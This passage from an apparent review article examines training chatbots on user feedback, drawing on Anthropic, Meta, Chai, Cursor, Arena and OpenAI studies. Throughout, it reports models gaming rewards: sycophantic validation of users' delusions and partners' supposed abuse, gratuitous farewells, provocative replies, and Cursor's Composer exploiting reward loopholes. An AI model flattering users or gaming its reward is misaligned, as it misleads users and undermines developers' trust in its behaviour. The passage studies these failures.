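They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they showed signs of distorted value judgments or actions. Those signs often included regret, such as when someone sent a message the chatbot had written and later felt it wasn't really theirs.

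This difference makes sense, because a user who has come to believe in a plot doesn't know that the belief is false. But it is also partly a result of the method. The classifier could only detect regret that users had typed into the chat, and people complaining to a chatbot rarely give it a thumbs-up. Most people who regret following its advice probably never go back to say so, and any thumbs-up they gave earlier stays in the data.

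The comparison is also weak because each conversation has only one rating, even if it contains a hundred replies, so it's unclear which replies the user liked. Nor is there an alternative reply to compare against. Someone who asks a chatbot to make all their decisions probably trusts it more than most people do, and might have given a more careful reply a thumbs-up too.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The share of thumbs-up also rose, from 73 percent in December 2024 to 84 percent in October 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the risky conversations with the average for the whole period. If all the risky conversations had come from June to October 2025, timing alone would have put their share of thumbs-up about 3 percentage points above that average.

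### Emphatic validation and moral verdicts

The team separately analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not users had rated them, to see what risky conversations look like. About one in 1,300 had severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in those about software (under 1 percent).

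When Claude distorted reality, it usually validated what the user already believed and seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users' stories became more elaborate over the conversation. In another group, users asked about their partners, and Claude called the partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users to leave them. These users kept asking whether they were in the wrong but seldom questioned Claude's judgment.

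The capital letters clearly express high arousal, and "abusive" is a moral-emotional word, so both patterns fit the predictions from research on sharing. This isn't a test of those predictions, because the descriptions come from general traffic, while the thumbs-up rates cover all risky conversations in the rated sample, whatever their tone. A reply that calls an ex-partner abusive also takes the user's side, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that users reward this even when the tone is flat.

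The persecution stories also complicate the prediction that users will reward excitement but not alarm. Being told that a conspiracy is real should be frightening, so if users give such replies a thumbs-up, they may welcome alarm when it confirms something they already feared.

### A test of a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons), which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

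The team first generated 3,600 conversations that ended with an invitation to give a risky reply, such as a request to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that most often drew risky replies from a model instructed to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, without those instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were risky. Finally, the team used best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, to see which replies the preference model would select.

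Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the share of risky replies much. The preference model therefore didn't favour risky replies as users' ratings suggest people do, perhaps because its training also rewarded honesty and harmlessness. The small average change can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with false claims.

In one example, an exhausted user with a report due asks the chatbot to decide what they should do next. The preference model scored a reply that told them to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes at 0.84. It scored a reply that also suggested eating first, but asked what felt more doable, at −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose the direct order 73 percent of the time. Those people would not obviously be wrong, since the user asked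 to be told what to do and the advice was sensible. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

### Votes between two answers

Public voting sites let users compare answers, which thumbs ratings do not. On Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It still ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, and in July 2026 it published text rankings with and without a correction for style. By October 2026 it also had leaderboards for web development, images and agents, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena also uses more than 5 million votes to run Max, a service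 that picks a model to answer each prompt, so the votes now influence which replies some people get.

A model can win votes with better content or with more appealing presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site at the time, introduced a method called style control to separate the two. It adds differences in style to the usual formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

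Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight of that feature. The regression estimates all the strengths and weights together. If a model that writes long answers wins often, and long answers also tend to win for other models, the regression attributes part of its success to length and lowers its estimated strength. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much larger difference in length than 500 against 520.

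LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with emoji and tone added. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applied a similar method to about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Compar:IA, 2026 |
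|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +27% | +8% |
| Bold text | +2% | +1% | +11% |
| Headings | +2% | +3% | +7% |
| Lists | +3% | +2% | +2% |
| Emoji | – | 0% | +3% |
| Varied vocabulary | – | – | +17% |

In the 2024 data, if two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56 percent of the time. Length seems to have mattered less on Compar:IA, perhaps because most answers there were already long, although the two sites' analyses scaled length differently. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 45 percent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, compared with 6 percent among longer ones. In a small arena described in *RSI Arena* (2026), however, the longer answer won 72 percent of 999 decisive votes.

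These weights could partly reflect quality, since a longer answer may be more complete and a better model may also format its answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this by comparing Compar:IA's rankings with a broad index of capability benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for every feature. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. Adjustment can still greatly change an individual model's rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

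Users may rely less on a response's appearance when they vote after longer conversations. Extra bold text was associated with 16 percent higher odds of winning when users voted after a single message, but only 3 percent higher odds after two or more. The figure for varied vocabulary, which users can notice only by reading, barely changed, from 16 to 14 percent. However, users chose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have had different questions.

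Capability explains much of what people value on these sites. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena data to estimate how much users had gained as models improved. Greater model intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the gain for the average user and 71 percent for coding. This fits the prediction that accuracy matters more where users can check it.

### Tone, and a model tuned for votes

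In its 2025 analysis, LMArena used a language model to sort answers into five tones, including "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and excited) and "neutral" (calm and factual). Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and positive ones 55 percent of the time. This weakly supports the part of the arousal prediction about excitement. In the regression, which controlled for the models, length and formatting, a very positive tone had only about an eighth of the weight of length.

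Very negative answers (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Arena suggests that some of these users had asked for that tone, with prompts like "Roast me". Enjoying a requested insult is different from reading alarming news about your own health, so this result doesn't show whether anxious replies earn higher ratings.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The public version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The difference shows how much tuning a model for votes might achieve. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta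 should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference.

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The model dropped in the rankings when LMArena controlled for style and tone. Emoji had almost no weight of their own in that analysis, so length and enthusiasm probably won the model more votes than the emoji that users noticed. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, so the 30-place gap can't be attributed to style alone.

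### Feedback that users type

Users also comment on replies in their next message, often without meaning to leave feedback for the developer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 English conversations from Chatbot Arena and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased a request in 37 cases and asked for clarification in 24. They pointed out a mistake and explained it in 18 cases, pointed one out without explaining it in 13, and praised the reply in only 9.

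The team then used a language model to extract about 174,000 pieces of feedback from a million conversations. Negative feedback outnumbered praise by about 15 to one. On Claude, by contrast, thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down by about four to one. The data come from different products and years, but users' motives could explain much of the difference, because correcting a chatbot helps a user get a better answer and thanking it doesn't. A company could therefore get opposite impressions of the same users depending on whether it looked at their ratings or at what they wrote in conversations.

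In a test, only 43 percent of what the automatic search extracted matched the feedback that a human had marked, and the search missed 42 percent of the human's cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still improved three models by fine-tuning them on replies that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in 69 to 82 percent of comparisons. But the originals had only been pretrained and had never learned to answer questions, so almost any collection of decent replies would probably have helped.

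*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports more discouraging results from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In some of the conversations the researchers read, users praised the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage it to do something harmful. A developer that rewarded all praised replies would reward some of this compliance too.

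Liu and colleagues also trained models to produce more replies like the praised ones and fewer like the criticised ones. This lowered the score of a small model, Vicuna-7B, on a benchmark of difficult user requests from 26 to 21 or 24, depending on the source of the feedback. It raised most of the scores of another small model, Mistral-7B, which had started out much worse. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies to address the users' complaints. Training Vicuna on these rewrites improved its scores on short, simple questions, but on the difficult requests it scored lower than when it was trained on the stronger model's fresh answers to random prompts.

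Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual tests underestimate such feedback. They asked models to revise replies that users had complained about. A strong model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases when it saw the complaint and 70 percent when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. In cases where the strong model fixed the problem only when it saw the complaint, a language model acting as judge preferred the successful revision 34 percent of the time. Automatic judges can apparently miss the same faults that a model can't find by itself.

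In the real conversations, though, an error counted as "fixed" as long as the revision addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. People who checked these verdicts agreed with them only weakly. The result is more convincing for errors the researchers had planted, because they knew the right answer. On those errors, seeing feedback raised the strong model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent.

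These experiments revised individual replies rather than training a model, so they don't contradict Liu and colleagues' results. Typed feedback may be excellent for fixing the conversation it appears in but much less useful for changing how a model responds to everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify complaints by whether they would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it put only 48 percent in that category. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for one may still want meat.

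### Who rates, and when

These signals come from different people at different moments. Sharma and colleagues warn that users may be more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down when a reply is unusually good or bad. The share of users who react at all may also be small, as with heart reactions at Meta.

Even the share of ratings that are thumbs-up is therefore a poor measure of how many users are satisfied. Suppose 90 percent of replies satisfy the user, and 0.5 percent of satisfied users and 1 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. About 82 percent of the ratings will be thumbs-up. The share will also be about 82 percent if only 60 percent of replies satisfy the user, but 1.5 percent of satisfied users and 0.5 percent of dissatisfied ones leave a rating.

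The mix of conversations that people rate can also change. Over the period, the share of Claude's rated conversations about software shrank, while the share about mental health, relationships and other personal subjects grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. If a company kept training on all its ratings, those conversations would gain influence over the model even if nobody intended it.

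People who vote on an arena usually came to compare models. On Compar:IA, 89 percent of votes came after a single message, before the user had seen either model handle a follow-up question. The public data don't identify users, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check whether a small group cast many of the votes.

Typed feedback comes disproportionately from users who continue the conversation, because those who give up after the first bad answer leave none. In the WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

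A company can reduce some of this self-selection by choosing when to ask for ratings. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard for which the company Scale periodically interrupts ordinary chats and asks users to compare their current model's reply with one from another, randomly chosen model. The ratings may still leave out users who don't want to answer, but the request doesn't depend on whether a reply was good or bad enough to make someone look for a rating button.

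## Production tests of models trained for user reactions and engagement

To find out how a model changes when it is trained to earn more positive user ratings, a company has to run an A/B test against a version trained without the ratings, because rating logs only show which conversations users liked. Few companies have published such tests. In the clearest one, Han and colleagues trained the model behind Meta AI to earn more heart reactions.

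### Three versions of Meta AI

The team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness score and 0.3 on a safety score. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

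| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in hearts is about 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive version and about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent. The team randomised users, not prompts, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

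Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent in the moderate version and 16 percent in the aggressive one, but percentages of a reward score mean little. The aggressive version's score fell by 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the moderate version.

Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. A user who said thank you got a wish for a wonderful day from the baseline, and a wish for a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity" from a version trained for hearts. Reply length hardly changed, because the team had made sure that the reward model's scores correlated little with it. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

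The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Its scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of A/B tests on ten earlier models, none of them trained for hearts. When the team trained against the reward model, the average score rose by 18 percent in the moderate version and 33 percent in the aggressive one. Hearts rose somewhat less.

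The reward model was poor at separating factual replies from non-factual ones, and user feedback may be only partly to blame. When the team read replies with hearts, it found that many were factual answers that users apparently thought were correct. So hearts did carry some information about accuracy, at least as users saw it, but the reward model didn't learn to use it. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and a small model can detect a cheerful tone much more easily than it can check a fact.

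Users seldom leave a heart when the chatbot declines a request, so the reward model also gave some appropriate refusals low scores. The team tried to filter this bias out of the data with little success and relied on the separate safety score instead.

### Why farewells won

Users of Meta AI often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. The heart then goes to the chatbot's goodbye, even if the user is grateful for an earlier reply. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were about twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart.

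Under the covariance rule, a ratio of two is enough to produce this increase. If replies were kept in proportion to the hearts they received, one round of selection would double the share of farewells from 0.72 to about 1.4 percent, and a second would raise it to 2.8 percent, the same as in the aggressive version. The real training was more complicated, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the result requires little selection.

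The training design also did little to discourage farewells. Each of the three scores had its own set of prompts. Replies to the heart prompts were graded only on the heart score, so only the KL penalty counted against an unhelpful goodbye there. Training also scored one reply at a time, so a goodbye was not penalized for ending a conversation the user wanted to continue. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the chatbot and it answers that it was nice chatting with them. In another, a user keeps typing gibberish and the aggressive version keeps saying goodbye.

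Farewells with the word "bye" explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Per million replies, the aggressive version wrote about 21,000 more that contained "bye" than the baseline did. If each of these had a 1 in 500 chance of a heart instead of 1 in 1,000, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone or from closing phrases without "bye".

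Shorter conversations could also have contributed. Both versions trained for hearts asked follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often as the baseline. Suppose conversations last ten replies and one in 100 ends with a heart, or one heart per 1,000 replies. If conversations instead end after eight replies and users are as happy as before, so that one in 100 still ends with a heart, hearts per reply rise by 25 percent. Han and colleagues don't report whether conversations got shorter, so it's hard to say how much of the 28 percent this explains.

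The team chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day feedback, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 percent higher. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but people who like a product tend both to leave hearts and to come back. The three-way test could have shown whether the extra hearts led users to return, but its published results cover only the hearts.

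### Fifteen versions of a companion model

Nie and colleagues describe a longer project on Meta's character chatbots, which play characters created by users. The team built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. The table shows how each post-launch version changed engagement compared with the version already in use. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the old version's, on prompts from the public and from internal testing.

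| Version | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth | Preferred, public prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
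| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

These gains are large for week-long tests, but they can't be attributed to thumbs ratings. The main reward came from annotators' judgments of how engaging the replies were, and predicted thumbs-ups only helped to choose training examples.

Version 9 also added the ability to draw pictures on request, and version 10 could send them without being asked. Nie and colleagues associate these features with gains in breadth of 1.7 and 2.1 percent, about the whole gain for each version, although they say other improvements contributed to version 10.

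Replies became more positive and less preachy over the series. A language model judge rated 47 percent of version 1's replies as positive, 56 percent of version 7's and 63 percent of version 8's. The share of replies without a preachy tone rose from 76 percent in version 4 to 91 percent in version 7 and 95 percent in version 11. Much of this happened before the launch, when the public had hardly used the product, so public ratings can't have been the main cause. Annotators who look for engaging replies apparently favour warmth too, so the heart button doesn't seem to be the only reason for the Meta AI models' cheerful tone.

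Average reply length fell from 52 tokens to 45, although longer answers tend to win on public voting sites. The team had filtered out comparisons whose two replies differed too much in length or number of emoji, to stop these features from deciding the ranking.

The paper describes a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which the team corrected by changing its data and guidelines. But the paper's results table lists emoji in only 16 and 17 percent of those versions' replies, down from 28 percent in version 1. The text and the table may be based on different test prompts.

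### The failure of version 12

On prompts from the public, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than version 11's more than 70 percent of the time. In the A/B test, however, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9 percent.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards unfamiliar replies that the reward model could not score reliably. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same failure with artificial preferences, but in this case real users supplied the true score. To guard against it, the Meta team now aims to keep the preference rate below 65 percent and ideally around 60.

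Their own results only weakly support that limit. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65 percent on public prompts, and both were among the most successful releases. The reward model's preference for version 12 was 27 points stronger on public prompts than on internal ones, while no other version had a gap of more than 11 points. One failure in eight releases isn't enough to establish either warning sign, but the gap between public and internal prompts fits the data better than the 65 percent limit.

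The paper also cites this failure as a reason not to use predicted user behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. This suggests that version 12 may have relied more on such predictions than later versions did. If so, the failure was partly due to live feedback.

### Biases in thumbs and continued chats

Nie and colleagues found four biases that make user signals easy to exploit. The first comes from delayed feedback. Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows. A reward model trained on those ratings scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

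Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night. This ending bias produced the farewells on Meta AI. Nie and colleagues link it to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT, since flattery is also common in closing messages.

The other two biases on the list allow a reward model to predict ratings without assessing the reply. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict the rating from the use. It can also predict the rating from signs that the user was already pleased a few messages earlier.

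In principle, such shortcuts shouldn't affect which of several replies to the same message wins, because the candidates share the same history. But they make a reward model look better at comparing replies than it is. Han and colleagues' figure of 85 percent has this weakness, since the replies with and without hearts came from different conversations. A model could also exploit the shortcuts if its replies can change the subject. For instance, if romantic chats get better ratings, a model might improve its ratings by steering ordinary chats towards romance.

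Nie and colleagues also showed that a feature can spread in training even when the reward model never sees it. They removed all emoji from the text before scoring, and the average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to imitation, since the training prompts contained earlier messages with emoji and language models tend to copy the style of preceding text.

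Besides imitation, the emoji may have spread because the reward model preferred cheerful wording and cheerful replies usually contain emoji. "Great point" spread this way in the earlier worked example. Repeating the experiment with prompts that contain no emoji would help separate the two causes. In either case, hiding a feature from the reward model isn't enough to stop it from spreading.

### Selecting replies that keep people talking

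Companies were optimising chatbots for engagement before either of these projects. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe experiments at Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The experiments left the chatbot unchanged. It wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model chose which one the user saw.

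One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and a third whether both would happen. The team tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Retention on day 30 |
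|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Selecting for continued conversation lengthened chats the most but improved retention the least, while selecting against regenerated replies did nearly the opposite. So two engagement measures on the same app can rank models differently. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' concern that extra use can come from impulse as well as value, though higher retention doesn't prove that users benefited either.

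Chai also asked users to rate about 5 percent of replies from one to four stars, and 84 percent of the ratings were four stars. Selecting replies likely to get four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2 percent, within the margin of error. Selecting for at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8 percent. When most ratings are four stars, the reward model may learn more from the low ones. Thumbs ratings could have the same problem when most are positive.

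The paper is rough, with an "X" in place of several results, and it measured what users did rather than how the replies changed. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined the replies themselves in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, an offline experiment with Meta's public research chatbot, BlenderBot. They used 3.1 million of its replies to real users to train classifiers, each predicting a different user response. Each classifier then picked the best of 20 candidate replies. A language model labelled the chosen replies, and crowdworkers compared them with the original model's replies. The last column shows how many more comparisons the new replies won than lost.

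| Selected for | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 17% | 9% | 32.5% | – |
| Any answer from the user | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1 point |
| An answer of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | 46% | +12 points |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% | 49% | +9.5 points |

Replies selected to keep the user talking were more often controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoked users feel they have to respond. Selecting for joy instead halved the share of controversial replies. The percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per model, so the increase from 17 to 24.5 percent could be partly due to chance.

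The tests at Meta, which bear on the prediction about arousal, found that approval favours excitement and warmth but found no sign that it favours anger. But hearts express affection, so users are unlikely to give one to an angry reply. Similarly, naming political opponents on Facebook attracted shares and angry reactions but had no clear effect on love reactions. If anger does spread through chatbots, signals such as continued conversation seem a more likely cause than hearts or thumbs-up. None of these experiments measured moral-emotional language, so they don't test the prediction about it.

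### Learning from complaints

Users can explain in a complaint what was wrong with a reply, which they can't do with a heart reaction. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used the WildChat logs to train a small Llama model on such complaints. By their count, users tried again with some feedback in 26.5 percent of messages and gave praise in only 1.25 percent. The model rewrote each criticised reply using the user's comment and was then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. This experiment was also offline, because the trained model was never deployed to WildChat's users.

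An AI judge compared the model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, taking each user's past preferences into account. The model won 32.5 percent of comparisons before training and 52 percent afterwards. But a version trained on rewrites made without the users' complaints won 46.3 percent, so the complaints seem to have added only about 6 of the nearly 20 percentage points gained.

The results also depended heavily on an ordinary reward model that filtered out poor rewrites and prompts. Training improved the result by 23.4 points with this filter and by 2.5 points without it. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues, who also trained on users' written feedback, got mixed results.

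Complaints can improve accuracy if they are correct. Because no public dataset had real users discussing hard problems, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the wrong step in a maths solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. However, the simulated users relied on human labels of where each error was, while real users who ask for help with a maths problem will often not know which step is wrong.

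### Code that users accept

Code is a useful contrast because users can often find out whether it works. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then:

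expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when p is above 25 percent. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Cursor rolled out new versions to users, collected their responses within about two hours and trained again.

The model released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to reject far fewer. That seems like a real improvement, and it came from giving the model the option to stay silent. The Meta AI model trained on the heart reward did not have that option.

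Acceptance is still only a proxy for usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates can favour many short, simple suggestions, such as closing brackets, because they are easy to accept. GitHub therefore also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code. An early version of its model, trained by reinforcement learning, favoured longer completions and padded the code with comments until GitHub added a penalty.

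In March 2026, Cursor reported using live feedback to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a process that can produce a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied messages. The new version was also 10.3 percent faster, which may account for part of the improvement. At Chai, an artificial one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 percent.

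Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls, such as a failed attempt to read a file. The model learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies with edits was falling and changed the reward again.

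How often a model asks questions depends heavily on the signal it is trained on. Training for hearts halved follow-up questions, and the thumbs-up model for Meta's characters scored clarifying questions too low. Selecting for any answer from the user made BlenderBot ask for information more often, and Composer's reward led to too many clarifying questions. None of these signals measured whether a question was needed.

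Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking easier to catch than simulated training does, because people trying to get work done won't put up with it. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but much less convincing for flattery, which users may not recognise, or for a security flaw that nobody has found.

### Stock phrases and short tests

The farewells on Meta AI fit the prediction that replies would become more alike across users. Meta's character model also overused certain expressions, including "OMG" (4.1 percent of its replies), "LOL" (3.3 percent) and "mind blown" (3.2 percent). Nie and colleagues found that the model was copying patterns in its training prompts, so user approval may have had little to do with these phrases. The team reduced repetitive phrases by 60 percent by cleaning up the prompts and example replies.

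A single chatbot can also adopt a tone that only some of its users want. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. The inferred preference was a serious, formal and professional tone for 84.5 percent of users and a casual, friendly and humorous one for 4.9 percent. WildChat users may differ from Meta AI users, and someone who asks for a formal cover letter might still enjoy a friendly chatbot. But hearts came disproportionately from emotional conversations, and the model trained on them served everyone.

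The tests at Meta show little about whether users eventually tire of a phrase or a tone. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change how they use a model as they get to know it, so a short test can pick up a novelty effect that later fades. Such a test can also miss improvements on tasks that users haven't yet learned to try. The model may also influence what people ask for. If it ends its replies by offering an easy follow-up task, users may accept and give it more of the work it does well, which raises its average score without making it better at anything.

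Chai's experiment ran for 30 days, long enough to detect some of this fading, but the retention advantage of all three reward models kept growing until the end of the month. Users apparently didn't tire of the selected replies that quickly, although Chai's method chose among four new replies each time and didn't train the chatbot to repeat the ones that had worked before.

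## The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it to everyone, although the update had done well in a test on a small number of users. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later added details from inside the company. The most detailed report is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews with current and former employees.

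### Flattery, anger and impulsive acts

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised them as geniuses. One of them jokingly pitched it a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and it replied that the plan "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

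People mostly joked about the flattery, but OpenAI also found more serious problems. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI didn't publish how often any of this happened.

Meta's models trained to earn heart reactions became more cheerful, with no sign of more anger. Thumbs ratings may differ, since an angry employee might well give a thumbs-up to a reply that insults their boss. Arousal explains the anger and impulsive acts on OpenAI's list, but not the doubt and sadness. A model that goes along with whatever the user already feels would do everything on the list.

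### Several changes at once

OpenAI's explanation became more specific over a week. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, on May 2, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and given it fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

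Changes that look harmless one at a time can have a large effect together. Suppose 20 percent of a model's replies are flattering before training, and the main reward scores them 0.2 lower than plain ones. With β = 0.1, training cuts their share to about 3 percent. Then suppose three changes each shift the gap by 0.1 in favour of flattery. One change alone would raise the share to about 8 percent, which a company might not notice. All three together would raise it to about 40 percent.

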